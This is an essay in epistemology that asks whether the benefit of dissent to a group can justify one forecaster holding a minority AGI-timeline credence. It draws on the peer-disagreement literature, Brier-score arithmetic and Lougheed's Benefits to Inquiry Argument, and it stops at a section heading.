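# Whether group epistemic benefit can justify an individual holding firm on AGI timelines

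## The dissenting forecaster and three ways of holding firm

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people in almost every field. Forecasts differ by decades, and a forecaster who sees that most of her colleagues disagree with her has to decide whether to give way. One reason to hold firm is that a community of inquirers may find the truth more reliably if some members keep defending minority views. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about how much this benefit can justify. It might give the dissenter a reason to believe the minority forecast, or only a reason to work on it, reason from it and argue for it.

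### Timelines and why they differ

A forecaster's AGI timeline is a probability distribution over many years, which no single date can summarize. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why the distribution matters in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027 and a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely single year was then 2028. His median, the year by which he thought there was a 50% chance of arrival, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that transforms the world, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

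Medians at least show how far apart forecasters are. On 27 November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) questioned Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which answered in April and May 2026, gave later dates still. Its median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039.

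Some of this spread comes from people forecasting different events under similar names. The panel used an unusually exact definition: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. "Superintelligence" and "full automation" refer to different thresholds.

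Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because forecasters can also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Two people may expect the same gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, while only one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how far away AGI is. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, this is a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, another co-author of AI 2027. Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI systems find ways to do better AI research with a fixed amount of computing power, the improved systems find further improvements, and this continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Past data are only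 indirect evidence, because the dispute is about what happens once AI does most of the research.

Forecasters who share a model can still disagree because they have to make their own judgments in using it. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) gave three forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The three forecasters used the same model but chose their own settings and weights. Lifland's median was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo differed far more on the date by which an automated coder was 90% likely to arrive, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

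### Credences, peers and deference

A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.2 in AGI by 2036 thinks it has a one in five chance. Everyday belief is coarser, since one either believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) allows "disagreement" to cover any difference in credence. Discussions of timelines need this broad usage because two forecasters at 20% and 40% disagree even though neither believes that AGI will come by 2036.

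An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and as likely to be right on the question. One peer may have spent longer on the problem while the other knows more of the background. In practice it is hard to tell who qualifies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A good record over 18 months is some evidence about who will be right about 2036, but I would not treat it as decisive.

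Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement requires moving one's credence towards the peer's. In the simplest version, two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 should both move to 0.5. Steadfastness is the view that one may sometimes keep one's original credence despite the disagreement. David Christensen, a conciliationist philosopher, says in an interview with Marshall, in *Disagreement*, that both camps let an adult dismiss a kindergartener's opinion. They disagree about whether a person may dismiss someone's opinion by relying on the very reasoning that the other person disputes. Steadfasters tend to allow this, at least where the reasoning was good, while conciliationists tend not to.

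Forecasters have names for the two stages of this process. An independent impression is the forecast a person reaches from her own models and arguments, before she counts other people's opinions as evidence. Other people's arguments may still shape it. Her all-things-considered forecast is the one she reaches after counting those opinions. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends that forecasters keep track of both and say which one they are giving. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* traces the need for such a term to a 2008 blog comment, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted name for each person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's.

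The August forecast by Lifland and colleagues contains a small example. One input was how long it takes for the extra speed AI gives programmers to double. Survey figures from the AI company Anthropic suggested about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because he was deferring to two researchers who felt the doubling took longer.

Deference of that kind is fairly harmless when the forecaster declares it. In a deference cascade, people adopt each other's opinions until many people's views rest on the evidence of a few. Suppose one person builds a model and gets 2030, a second adopts 2030 out of respect for the first, and a third hears the date from both and grows confident because two people agree, though only the first has done any analysis. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that the timelines in circulation might go back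 to about ten people. Clarke had no data on this and launched a survey to collect some. Besides the double counting, *Dangers of deference* points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detailed thinking behind it, so they can't revise it properly when new evidence appears.

### Nine forecasters

Suppose nine forecasters estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. They all use the panel's definition of AGI and regard one another as peers. Eight say 90%. The ninth has built her own model, which gives 20%. She thinks that AI research will run short of computing power for experiments, and that better software will not make up the shortage.

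Her 20% is close to what the expert panel's figures imply. Multiplying the panel's 80% by its 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, three years after her cut-off, so she is a dissenter only among these eight. The 20% is her independent impression. Her all-things-considered forecast depends on how far she should update on the eight opinions, and that depends on how many of the eight worked the question out for themselves.

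Advice to the dissenting forecaster to hold firm could apply to her credence, her working premise or her public case. Her credence is the probability she sincerely assigns to AGI by 2036 after hearing everyone else. Her working premise is the assumption on which she builds her research. She might, for example, design a five-year study that assumes computing power will hold back progress. Her public case is the position she defends in papers and meetings.

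A forecaster can hold firm in one of these ways without holding firm in the others. Choosing what to do has no counterpart to suspending judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She should suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to treat the patient. The dissenter likewise has to spend next year on some project, whatever her credence. Aird reports independent impressions freely but bases decisions, including career decisions, on all-things-considered beliefs. A commenter on *Independent impressions* objected that research choices should follow the independent impression, because if everyone plans from a similar all-things-considered view, the community may put too much of its effort into the most likely scenario. Aird answered that people could keep track of their uncertainty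 and divide the work among scenarios, taking into account who is good at what. Neither proposed that anyone change a credence for the sake of the group.

### What the group might gain

Even a conciliationist can find attractive the idea that the nine do better as a group if the dissenter does not give way. Christensen told Marshall that having a lot of opinionated inquirers might be good for discovering truths, perhaps because they would be more motivated to do research. He did not think this would make their beliefs rational.

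Applied to her credence, the argument is that conviction keeps her investigating. If she moved to 85%, she might lose interest in the computing shortage or stop noticing the evidence for it, and nobody else in the group is looking into it. On this view, she should therefore stay at 20%.

But the group could get the same findings if she changed only her working premise. It lacks a study of how fast AI research advances when computing power stays fixed, and she can run that study at a credence of 20% or 85%, provided she is willing to spend the time. If the trouble is that the eight have never had to answer a serious objection, a well-argued public case may be enough. They would have to set out their assumptions in reply whether or not she thought her own side was probably right.

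"She should hold firm" can mean any of these, so it is easy to confuse them. Evidence that groups benefit from vigorous argument supports having someone argue. Further argument is needed to show that the person arguing should be confident, and more still to show that her confidence would be justified.

The difference matters in practice because other people act on the number she states. Suppose a funder is considering a training programme that pays off only if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036. Ord makes a similar calculation for a book that takes five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. By the same arithmetic, the training programme keeps 80% of its value if the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%, as the dissenter says, and 10% if it is 90%, as her colleagues say.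 If she privately believes the chance is now 80% but still says 20% for the good of the debate, a funder who trusts her will value the programme at four times what her real opinion supports.

Much larger decisions can depend on such numbers. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. The largest single influence on their forecasts was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how fast Anthropic was progressing. They wrote that if the forecast was right, it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Readers weighing that appeal need to know that the forecasters believe the forecasts they publish.

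Her research agenda affects the group differently, by changing what the nine will know in five years. If her study finds that progress stalls without more computing power, the eight have a reason to lower their credences; if it finds no stall, she has a reason to raise hers. The result is useful even if nobody trusts her credence, and if the agenda proves a bad bet, she mainly loses her own time and the chance to study something else.

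Her public case is more awkward, because listeners may mistake a spirited argument for a report of her credence. Another commenter on Aird's post blurred this distinction by suggesting that people whose main value to the community lies in sharing opinions should attend mostly to direct evidence and to some extent ignore testimony. Their beliefs would then be less useful for their own decisions, but the opinions they shared would be more valuable to everyone else. A dissenter who followed this advice literally would accept a worse credence in order to make a better contribution.

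Some philosophers hold that only evidence bears on what the forecaster should believe, whatever good her belief would do. Epistemic consequentialists reply that beliefs, or the rules for forming them, are justified by how much true belief they promote, so benefits to the group could count. On other accounts, her credence follows the evidence and she holds firm in one of three other ways. She may accept the late date, adopting a policy of using it as a premise whether or not she believes it. She may pursue it, working to develop and test a theory that deserves the effort even if it is probably false. Or she may endorse it in Will Fleisher's sense, making a resilient commitment to defend a theory during inquiry, which does not require believing it.

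## The view that belief answers only to evidence

Evidentialism is the view that a credence is rational when it fits the evidence a person has at the time. An evidentialist can agree that the nine forecasters will learn more if the dissenter keeps up her opposition, and still deny that this bears on what she should believe about 2036. She also doesn't have to side with the majority, because other people's opinions are evidence whose weight depends on how they arrived at them. Her evidence alone may give her good reason to stay well below 90%.

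### What eight opinions are worth

The simplest version of conciliationism gives each independent opinion the same weight as one's own. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, calls this the equal weight view and eventually rejects it, but first motivates it with a comparison. Two people own equally reliable thermometers, and one thermometer reads 68 degrees while the other reads 72. Neither owner has reason to favour a reading just because it came from her own thermometer, and it is natural to think the same about judgments. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* describes this as a symmetry in which neither of two peers seems better placed than the other.

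With more than two people, the equal weight view works only for credences. Kelly imagines a world of two theists and one atheist. If all three became agnostics, the atheist's opinion would count for as much as the other two together, and if they settled the question by majority vote, the atheist's opinion would hardly count at all. Averaging the credences avoids both results. The nine forecasters' average is (8 × 0.90 + 0.20) ÷ 9, or about 0.82, so the dissenter should move from 20% to about 82% if all eight of her colleagues judged the question independently.

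Now suppose that the eight never analysed the question and all took their 90% from the same published forecast. She then has two sources to average, that forecast and her own model, which gives (0.90 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.55, or 55%. If the eight opinions are based on two separate analyses, she should move to 67%, and if they are based on four, to 76%. The first few analyses make the most difference, since a second adds 12 points while going from four to eight adds only 6.

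Usually she won't know how much copying went on. If she thinks it equally likely that all eight worked independently and that all eight copied, her estimate should be halfway between the two answers, at about 69%. She can improve on that by asking her colleagues where their numbers came from. Some may have checked the published forecast for mistakes before adopting it. Eight people who checked and found none provide stronger evidence than one person's word, though weaker evidence than eight fresh analyses. Sam Clarke's suspicion that the timelines in circulation go back to about ten people would matter a great deal here if someone confirmed it.

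This discount for copying is different from a benefit of dissent, though the two are easy to confuse because copying makes both larger. When colleagues repeat one another, their agreement carries less information about AGI, and the group also has more need of a critic. Suppose the eight copied, but the group is about to disband, so her dissent can do it no good. She should still be at 55%. If the eight instead worked independently, the average is still 82%, even if the group badly needs a stubborn critic to attack its assumptions.

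Averaging is a simple rule, but it can never produce a number outside the range of the opinions averaged, even when several people have separate evidence pointing the same way. Suppose all nine started at 50% and each then gathered evidence that nobody else had. Each of the eight colleagues who end at 90% has found evidence that favours AGI by 2036 at nine to one, and the dissenter has found evidence against it at four to one. Multiplying these odds together gives more than ten million to one in favour. Nobody should believe that figure, because nine people who read the same papers and benchmark results don't have nine separate bodies of evidence. If the eight opinions rest on a single forecast, multiplying gives nine to four, or 69%, where averaging gave 55%. The exact percentages depend on the rule, but on either rule the dissenter should move less when fewer separate analyses lie behind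 the majority.

Giving the nine equal weight also assumes that they are peers, and real colleagues seldom are in the strict sense. The philosopher Nathan King, whose point Kraay takes up in *Elgin’s Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, observes that two inquirers rarely have exactly the same evidence or equal skill in responding to it, and rarely have good reason to think that they do. King proposes an easier test, under which a person should become less confident if she has no reason to think that her overall position makes her more likely to be right than someone who disagrees. The dissenter may have such a reason, because she has built a model of AI research and perhaps most of the eight haven't. If that justifies giving her estimate the weight of three people, the average with eight independent colleagues drops from 82% to 71%.

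### Grounds for staying closer to 20%

Steadfast philosophers think evidence can justify her in holding firmer than this. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments on a question, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it irrational for her to keep her belief. On this view, called the right-reasons view, how far each side should move depends on whose original opinion better reflected their shared evidence. If the argument about the computing shortage is as strong as the dissenter thinks, and her colleagues have misjudged it, she may stay near 20% and they should come down towards her.

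Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He starts from the widely shared premise that it is irrational to hold a belief while judging that rationality forbids it. Suppose the evidence requires a conclusion, but a colleague persuades someone that the evidence forbids it. She is then irrational whether she keeps the conclusion against her own judgment or drops it and violates the requirement. Titelbaum infers that a false belief about what rationality requires is itself a rational mistake, even when apparently good testimony supports it. It follows that the peer who judged the shared evidence correctly should keep her conclusion.

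A 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann challenges these views. It shows that people who start from the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge among them. Kelly replies that assuming shared priors amounts to assuming that everyone already agrees about what any piece of evidence would show. AGI forecasters do not agree about that, as Erdil and Lifland's dispute over benchmarks shows, so the theorem does not settle their disagreements.

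In Christensen's more damaging objection, a diner splitting a restaurant bill works out in his head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is equally good at arithmetic gets $45. On the right-reasons view, the diner may keep his answer if $43 is correct. But then he could also keep it if he were dining with 17 expert calculators who all got $45. Christensen thinks that would be grossly irrational even if the diner happened to be right, because the agreement of 17 experts is strong evidence that he made a mistake. Defenders of right reasons can answer that they are explaining which belief is justified, and that a person may be justified without being able to tell. That may be correct, but it is little help to the dissenter, because all nine forecasters think they have weighed the evidence properly and she needs to know how likely it is that she is the one who has.

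Kelly makes a subtler argument in his later paper. Suppose two people share the same evidence, one has a credence of 0.7 and the other a slightly lower one, and each has always recognised that the other's credence would also be reasonable. It is hard to see why meeting should oblige either to change. An equal-weight theorist can avoid the problem by accepting the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly finds this less plausible the more finely one measures belief. It is hardly plausible in AGI forecasting, where nobody could show that the evidence supports 20% and rules out 23%. This gives the dissenter some room to hold firm, though probably only a few percentage points. Christensen points out that a large disagreement is itself a sign that at least one credence lies outside the reasonable range, and this applies to a gap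 as wide as the one between 20% and 90%.

Peter van Inwagen defends firmness by drawing on his own disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis believed, and argued with great skill, that there are infinitely many possible worlds, all as real as this one. Van Inwagen had made every argument he could against this view and Lewis had understood them all, but neither had changed his mind. Elgin's *Persistent disagreement* quotes van Inwagen's best guess at the reason, which was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked and that he could not communicate. Elgin also rejects Lewis's worlds, but she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that she has any insight Lewis lacked, apart from the "utterly question-begging insight" that she is right and he is wrong.

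The dissenter might say something similar. Years of working with her model could have given her a feel for how research slows when experiments are scarce, and people sometimes know more than they can put into words. But each of the eight could claim an unspoken feel for how quickly software improves. Her insight counts in her favour only if something outside the disagreement supports it, such as a record of correct hunches about research bottlenecks.

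In 2026 the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, made the most confident recent case for refusing to defer. He argued that superforecasters' views on AI should be "basically no update" for anyone else. Larsen would defer to people with a good record in exactly the domain at issue, and to specialists in fields like mathematics, where it is easy to check who is right. He would also defer to people whose arguments regularly and rightly change his mind, and to honest people much cleverer than himself. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions. In his view, they had consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks, and becoming a superforecaster was a much weaker test of judgment about AI than a career in mathematics is of being right about mathematics. The few he had talked to seemed smart and reasonable but did not know much about AI. He mostly heard general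 arguments, such as that new technologies have rarely threatened extinction.

One critic replied that this was partly circular, because Larsen was using his own views about what good reasoning about AI looks like to dismiss superforecasters who disagreed with those views. The critic accepted that the benchmark forecasts counted against superforecasters but asked by how much. A forecast of AI's effects also depends on regulation and how quickly people adopt the technology, and nobody has a proven record on all of these together.

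Larsen agreed that he was bootstrapping from his own views but denied that the argument was circular. He said that one legitimate reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, and that he could only use his own judgment to decide whether arguments were correct. He had claimed only that this reason was missing. He added that most of the dispute was about choosing the right base rate, since he thinks AI resembles a new species more than an ordinary technology.

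The reply is right that if someone's arguments seem bad to Larsen, those arguments give him no reason to defer to that person. But it doesn't follow that he may ignore the person's conclusion, because people who argue poorly can still be reliable, and his low opinion of their arguments comes from the reasoning they dispute. The benchmark record is better evidence, because anyone can score old forecasts without first deciding whether AI is like a new species. Todd's scoring pointed the same way.

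None of this helps the dissenter much. She regards the eight as peers, so she has no bad record to cite against them. The forecasters whose records look worst expected too little from AI, and she expects less from it than her colleagues do.

Larsen also thinks that groups reason better when their members defer less, but the advice he bases on this is mainly about what people should say to one another. His argument for giving superforecasters so little weight is about how reliable they are, and an evidentialist can accept that kind of reason.

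### Why a benefit is not evidence

Suppose the dissenter has done all this and concluded that the eight copied one forecast, so her evidence supports 55%. Could a benefit to the group still justify her staying at 20%?

Christensen wrote in 2007 that some kinds of inquiry might go best when investigators have "irrationally high levels of confidence in a variety of pet hypotheses", but that this benefit would not make their confidence any more rational.

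Kraay argues that Christensen's remark begs the question against standing firm for the community's sake, because the two sides disagree about whether such benefits can make firmness rational. That is a fair complaint about the remark on its own. However, Kraay defends firmness in acceptance, which does not require belief, and when he quotes Christensen he replaces "belief" with "acceptance". Evidentialists can support their view of belief with more than Christensen's assertion.

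They can begin with how much accuracy is lost through the extra firmness. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A credence of 20% that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 scores (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64, if it arrives by then and 0.20², or 0.04, if it doesn't. If the evidence supports 55%, the expected score for staying at 20% is 0.55 × 0.64 + 0.45 × 0.04 = 0.37, compared with 0.2475 for a credence of 55%.

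The difference is 0.1225, which is (0.55 − 0.20)². The extra expected penalty always equals the square of the distance between a person's credence and the probability that her evidence supports. Small departures therefore add very little, but being off by 35 points adds 49 times as much as being off by 5. The dissenter would do better to answer 50% to everything, since the penalty would then be 0.25 whatever happens. If her colleagues had judged independently and the evidence supported 82%, staying at 20% would add more than 0.38 to her expected penalty.

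If 2036 ends without AGI, she will have been lucky, and her 20% will score far better than 55% would have. The expected penalty measures how good her credence looks on the evidence she has now, which is the only evidence she can use to choose it.

A defender of group benefit can accept all these figures and point out that they cover only one of the nine forecasters. If the evidence supports 55%, the expected penalty for each of the eight at 90% is also 0.1225 higher than it would be at 55%. If the dissenter's stubbornness brought each of them down by only three points, to 87%, each colleague's expected penalty would fall by about 0.02. The eight penalties together would fall by about 0.16, which is more than staying at 20% adds to hers. So her loss of accuracy doesn't refute the appeal to group benefit unless it is wrong to add up the scores this way.

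Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that there is. His main example comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He lies too badly to fool the review board, so he can get the money only if he comes to believe in God. The grant would fund research that gave him many new true beliefs and corrected many false ones. Berker expects most people to agree that believing in God on this basis would not be rational or justified. Yet if gaining enough true beliefs could justify holding a false one, the scientist's belief would seem to be justified.

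Berker objects to epistemic consequentialism in general, including versions that count avoiding false beliefs as well as gaining true ones. Consequentialist theories in ethics seem to permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five, and critics say that such theories ignore the separateness of persons. Berker argues that the epistemic theories ignore the separateness of propositions, because whether a belief in one proposition is justified does not depend on whether holding it would lead to more truth about others. Some trade-offs between people do seem acceptable in ethics, but Berker thinks that trade-offs between propositions are never acceptable in justifying beliefs.

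The theorist might reply that only the truth and falsity of present beliefs count, which would make the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker answers with a case in which the gain is immediate. Someone believes three equally plausible propositions and learns that they form a paradox, because they cannot all be true. He has excellent evidence that exactly one is false, but after a few minutes he gives up and goes back to believing all three. He now has two true beliefs and one false one, which is a net gain if truths and falsehoods count equally, but he should have suspended judgment. If the theorist counts a false belief as more than twice as bad as a true one is good, Berker can use a paradox with more propositions.

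Unlike the scientist, the dissenter would help to find the truth about the same question on which she holds firm. Her colleagues may end up with better credences about whether AGI will arrive by 2036, and in a few years so may she. Berker says in a footnote that the good a belief does for someone's later beliefs about the same proposition is just as irrelevant to whether it is justified now. He also points out that most of the theorists he is criticising count only the believer's own true and false beliefs, so they would not count the 0.16 that her colleagues gain. To justify her 20% by its benefits, a theorist would have to count later gains in the accuracy of other people's beliefs. Some epistemic consequentialists are willing to revise their theories to answer Firth and Berker.

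Her 20% came from a serious model, but she is still comparable to the scientist who adopts a religion for money, because the model's output is already part of the evidence that supports 55%. If the model were good enough to support 20% by itself, she could stay there without appealing to the benefit to the group. Otherwise, the 35-point difference rests on that benefit alone, just as the scientist's belief in God rests on the grant.

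Even philosophers who value committed advocates tend to hold that belief should answer only to evidence. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, argues that inquiry needs researchers who will defend theories that are probably false. But he treats it as a basic assumption that nobody should believe a proposition while thinking its negation more probable.

### Whether she could believe for the group's sake

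It is also doubtful whether a benefit could be her reason for believing anything. Someone who asks herself whether she believes that AGI will arrive by 2036 answers by thinking about chips, algorithms and research budgets, not by looking inward. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. From a person's own point of view, she answers the question of what to believe by answering the question of what is true. The value of dissent doesn't help answer the second question. She can infer from the scarcity of compute that AGI will probably come later, but inferring it from her colleagues' need for a critic would plainly be a mistake.

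Jonathan Adler, whose view Elgin describes, holds that people cannot choose what to believe when they consider a body of evidence. They reach different conclusions because the evidence affects them differently. If he is right, the dissenter cannot decide on 20% when she thinks the evidence supports 55%, just as she cannot decide to be convinced by an argument she finds unconvincing.

Bernard Williams offered the best-known explanation of why people cannot believe at will in *Deciding to believe* (1973). He thought that beliefs aim at truth and that believing at will is impossible because of what belief is, whereas our inability to blush at will is merely a fact about human bodies. In the course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), Berker finds two arguments in the passage. The first is that someone who could acquire a belief at will would know that she could acquire it whether or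 not it was true. Before acquiring it, she could then hardly think of it as a belief, since a belief is supposed to represent how things are. The second is that, afterwards, she could not regard the claim as true while knowing that she had chosen to believe it without regard to its truth.

The handout also lists weak points. Someone might be able to choose what to believe only when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, in which case she would never be believing regardless of the truth. The argument about the time afterwards assumes that anyone who can believe at will must be able to catch herself having done it. But she might know that she has this ability without being able to identify any belief she chose, just as people know that they forget things but can't know of a particular fact that they have forgotten it and still have. Peels (2015), in *Believing at Will Is Possible*, looks for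 exceptions among self-fulfilling beliefs, where the truth of a claim depends on whether one believes it. Beliefs about the date of AGI are unlikely to qualify, because one forecaster's private credence has almost no effect on that date. If the evidence left a range of credences open, she might be able to settle on the lowest, but that would put her only a few points below 55%, nowhere near 20%.

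Involuntariness can also be a problem for the evidentialist. If the dissenter has no control over her credence, it is odd to tell her that she ought to move to 55%. Elgin draws this conclusion about the whole debate over disagreement, which she compares to arguing about whether she should be less than six feet tall. An evidentialist can answer that people assess many things nobody chooses, such as how good someone's memory is, and that a credence can likewise be good because it fits the evidence, whether or not the person could have had a different one. The argument from transparency therefore seems stronger than the argument from involuntariness. It doesn't depend on any general claim about control, only on the fact that benefits to the group don't help anyone work out when AGI will arrive.

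She could still make herself believe something indirectly. Pascal thought that a person who saw the advantage of believing in God could not just decide to believe, but could keep company with believers and go to mass until faith came. The handout adds hypnosis and the philosophers' imaginary belief pills, and compares such methods to making oneself blush by getting into an embarrassing situation. The dissenter might stop reading her colleagues' papers and spend her time with people who also expect a computing shortage. After a year or two, her sincere estimate might be 20% again.

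In that case the good of the group would have been her reason for avoiding the papers, but not her reason for thinking that AGI is unlikely by 2036. If anyone asked why she thought so, she would talk about computing power, and she would be relying on evidence she had selected for another purpose. Whether the plan was worth carrying out is a practical question, like whether the scientist should try to get the grant, and the answer has no bearing on how likely AGI is by 2036.

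## The view that benefit to the group can justify belief

If someone paid the dissenting forecaster to stay at 20%, the money would give her no reason to think AGI unlikely. Some philosophers think a benefit to her group is different. Her colleagues could gain a more accurate view of when AGI will arrive, and accuracy is what people want from beliefs. These philosophers think this kind of benefit can help justify what a researcher believes as well as what she works on.

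### Lougheed's argument

The philosopher Kirk Lougheed gives the most explicit version. Lougheed (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, calls it the Benefits to Inquiry Argument. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. A researcher reasonably believes a claim that belongs to her research, before she learns that her peers disagree about it.
2. If she also reasonably believes that continuing to believe the claim will bring future epistemic benefits, such as true beliefs or better understanding, then it is rational for her to hold firm.
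3. She does reasonably believe that continuing to believe it will bring such benefits.
4. So it is rational for her to hold firm on that claim within her research.

The first premise requires strong evidence about the claim itself, so nobody can defend a groundless opinion by pointing to the value of diversity. The dissenter meets this condition because, before she heard from the eight, her model gave her an 80% credence that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2036.

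The argument also covers only beliefs that are part of the believer's research. Lougheed considers a scientist with strong evidence that her partner is unfaithful, who could not bear to work if she believed it. Trusting her partner would lead to more discoveries, but Lougheed's argument does not justify that trust, because it is not part of her research. The argument excludes Firth's scientist, who needs to believe in God to get his grant, for the same reason. This restriction rules out some embarrassing cases, but it needs its own justification. If future discoveries can make a belief rational, it is unclear why the belief has to be about the same subject as the discoveries.

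Lougheed's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who tried to prevent childbed fever, which then contributed to death rates of over 20% among pregnant women. Semmelweis ordered medical students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before deliveries, and cases in his division fell to 1.27%. Most of the medical profession rejected his explanation. Lougheed argues that a conciliationist Semmelweis would have had to become much less confident, and would probably never have written his book or defended his ideas so vigorously.

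An evidentialist can answer that the fall in cases gave Semmelweis excellent evidence. Lougheed thinks this begs the question, because Semmelweis had no reason independent of the dispute to trust his own assessment over his colleagues'. But a fall that large after a deliberate change is a better reason than a feeling of having reasoned well, and others could have tried the same change. Lougheed's examples are also a biased sample, since Semmelweis, Galileo and Darwin are all famous because they turned out to be right. To learn whether stubbornness helps inquiry, one would also have to count the stubborn researchers who were wrong.

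*Disagreement and Change of View*, Lougheed's doctoral dissertation, discusses a case whose outcome isn't yet known. The palaeontologist Gerard Gierlinski found what looked like human footprints on Crete, and his team dated them to 5.6 million years ago. That would make them about two million years older than the footprints known from Africa, where most scientists think humans originated. The team took six and a half years to publish the finding, after many rejections. Lougheed is surely right that science does better if people consider it. But for that to happen, the team had to keep submitting the paper and a journal had to publish it, and it doesn't follow that the team's confidence was justified.

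The dissertation also adds conditions that limit when a dissenter can use the argument. One is that the researcher herself must stand to benefit in the long run, because Lougheed thinks that an individual should not sacrifice truth for her community. The forecaster can probably meet this condition, since a study of the computing shortage would improve her own view of 2036 along with everyone else's. But a dissenter who expected only her colleagues to learn something could not use the argument.

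Lougheed's Giving Up Principle also requires her to stop believing a claim when reasons she knows about ought to convince her that she is mistaken. He admits that the principle is vague, and it creates a problem for his view here because conciliationists think that eight independent opinions are such a reason. If the opinions count, she must give up her belief, but excluding them already assumes that disagreement may be set aside.

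Most of Lougheed's evidence supports the third premise. Besides the historical cases, he cites the economist Scott Page's models, in which varied groups of smart problem-solvers outperform more talented but uniform groups under certain conditions. The variety in these models is in how problem-solvers represent a problem and search for solutions. The dissenter would still have her unusual model if her credence were 55%, so she could contribute this kind of variety without being stubborn.

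Evidentialists mainly object to the second premise, which Lougheed largely assumes. He replies that such benefits give epistemic reasons, and explains how in two main ways.

### Indirect reasons

Lougheed and Simpson (2016), in *Indirect epistemic reasons and religious belief*, argue that the epistemically good results of believing something can be an epistemic reason to believe it. The reason is indirect because it comes from truths that holding the belief would help people find, not from evidence for the belief. They acknowledge that this seems to lead to the absurd conclusion that a person could rationally believe something while judging that her evidence points the other way.

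They avoid the absurdity by applying such reasons only to the choice among attitudes that a person's evidence already permits. In a passage that Kraay quotes in *Elgin’s Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, they describe someone who has identified a range of such attitudes and has some influence over which of them she holds. If one attitude in the range would have better epistemic consequences overall, she has an epistemic reason to favour it.

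Suppose the dissenter has concluded that the eight copied one forecast, and that her evidence permits any estimate from 50% to 60%. She may then settle on 50% because nobody else in the group leans that way. She can admit this reason to herself, since her evidence permits 50% and the group's interest only decides her choice within the range. If 55% is the best single estimate, choosing 50% adds only 0.0025 to her expected Brier penalty. But an indirect reason of this kind can't justify an estimate of 20%, which is 30 points below the bottom of the range.

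Lougheed and Simpson argue that these reasons are epistemic because they have a parity between people that is typical of epistemic reasons and missing from practical ones. A natural reading is that evidence of a computing shortage is a reason for anyone who has it, while a payment for believing in the shortage is a reason only for the person paid. It is doubtful that the value of dissent passes this test. It favours 20% for the ninth forecaster because the other eight are at 90%, and if they all joined her at 20%, the group would need someone to defend 90%. Evidence of a shortage, by contrast, still supports a late date when more people notice it. All nine may share a more general reason to maintain disagreement, but that reason doesn't favour any particular date.

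### Justification over time

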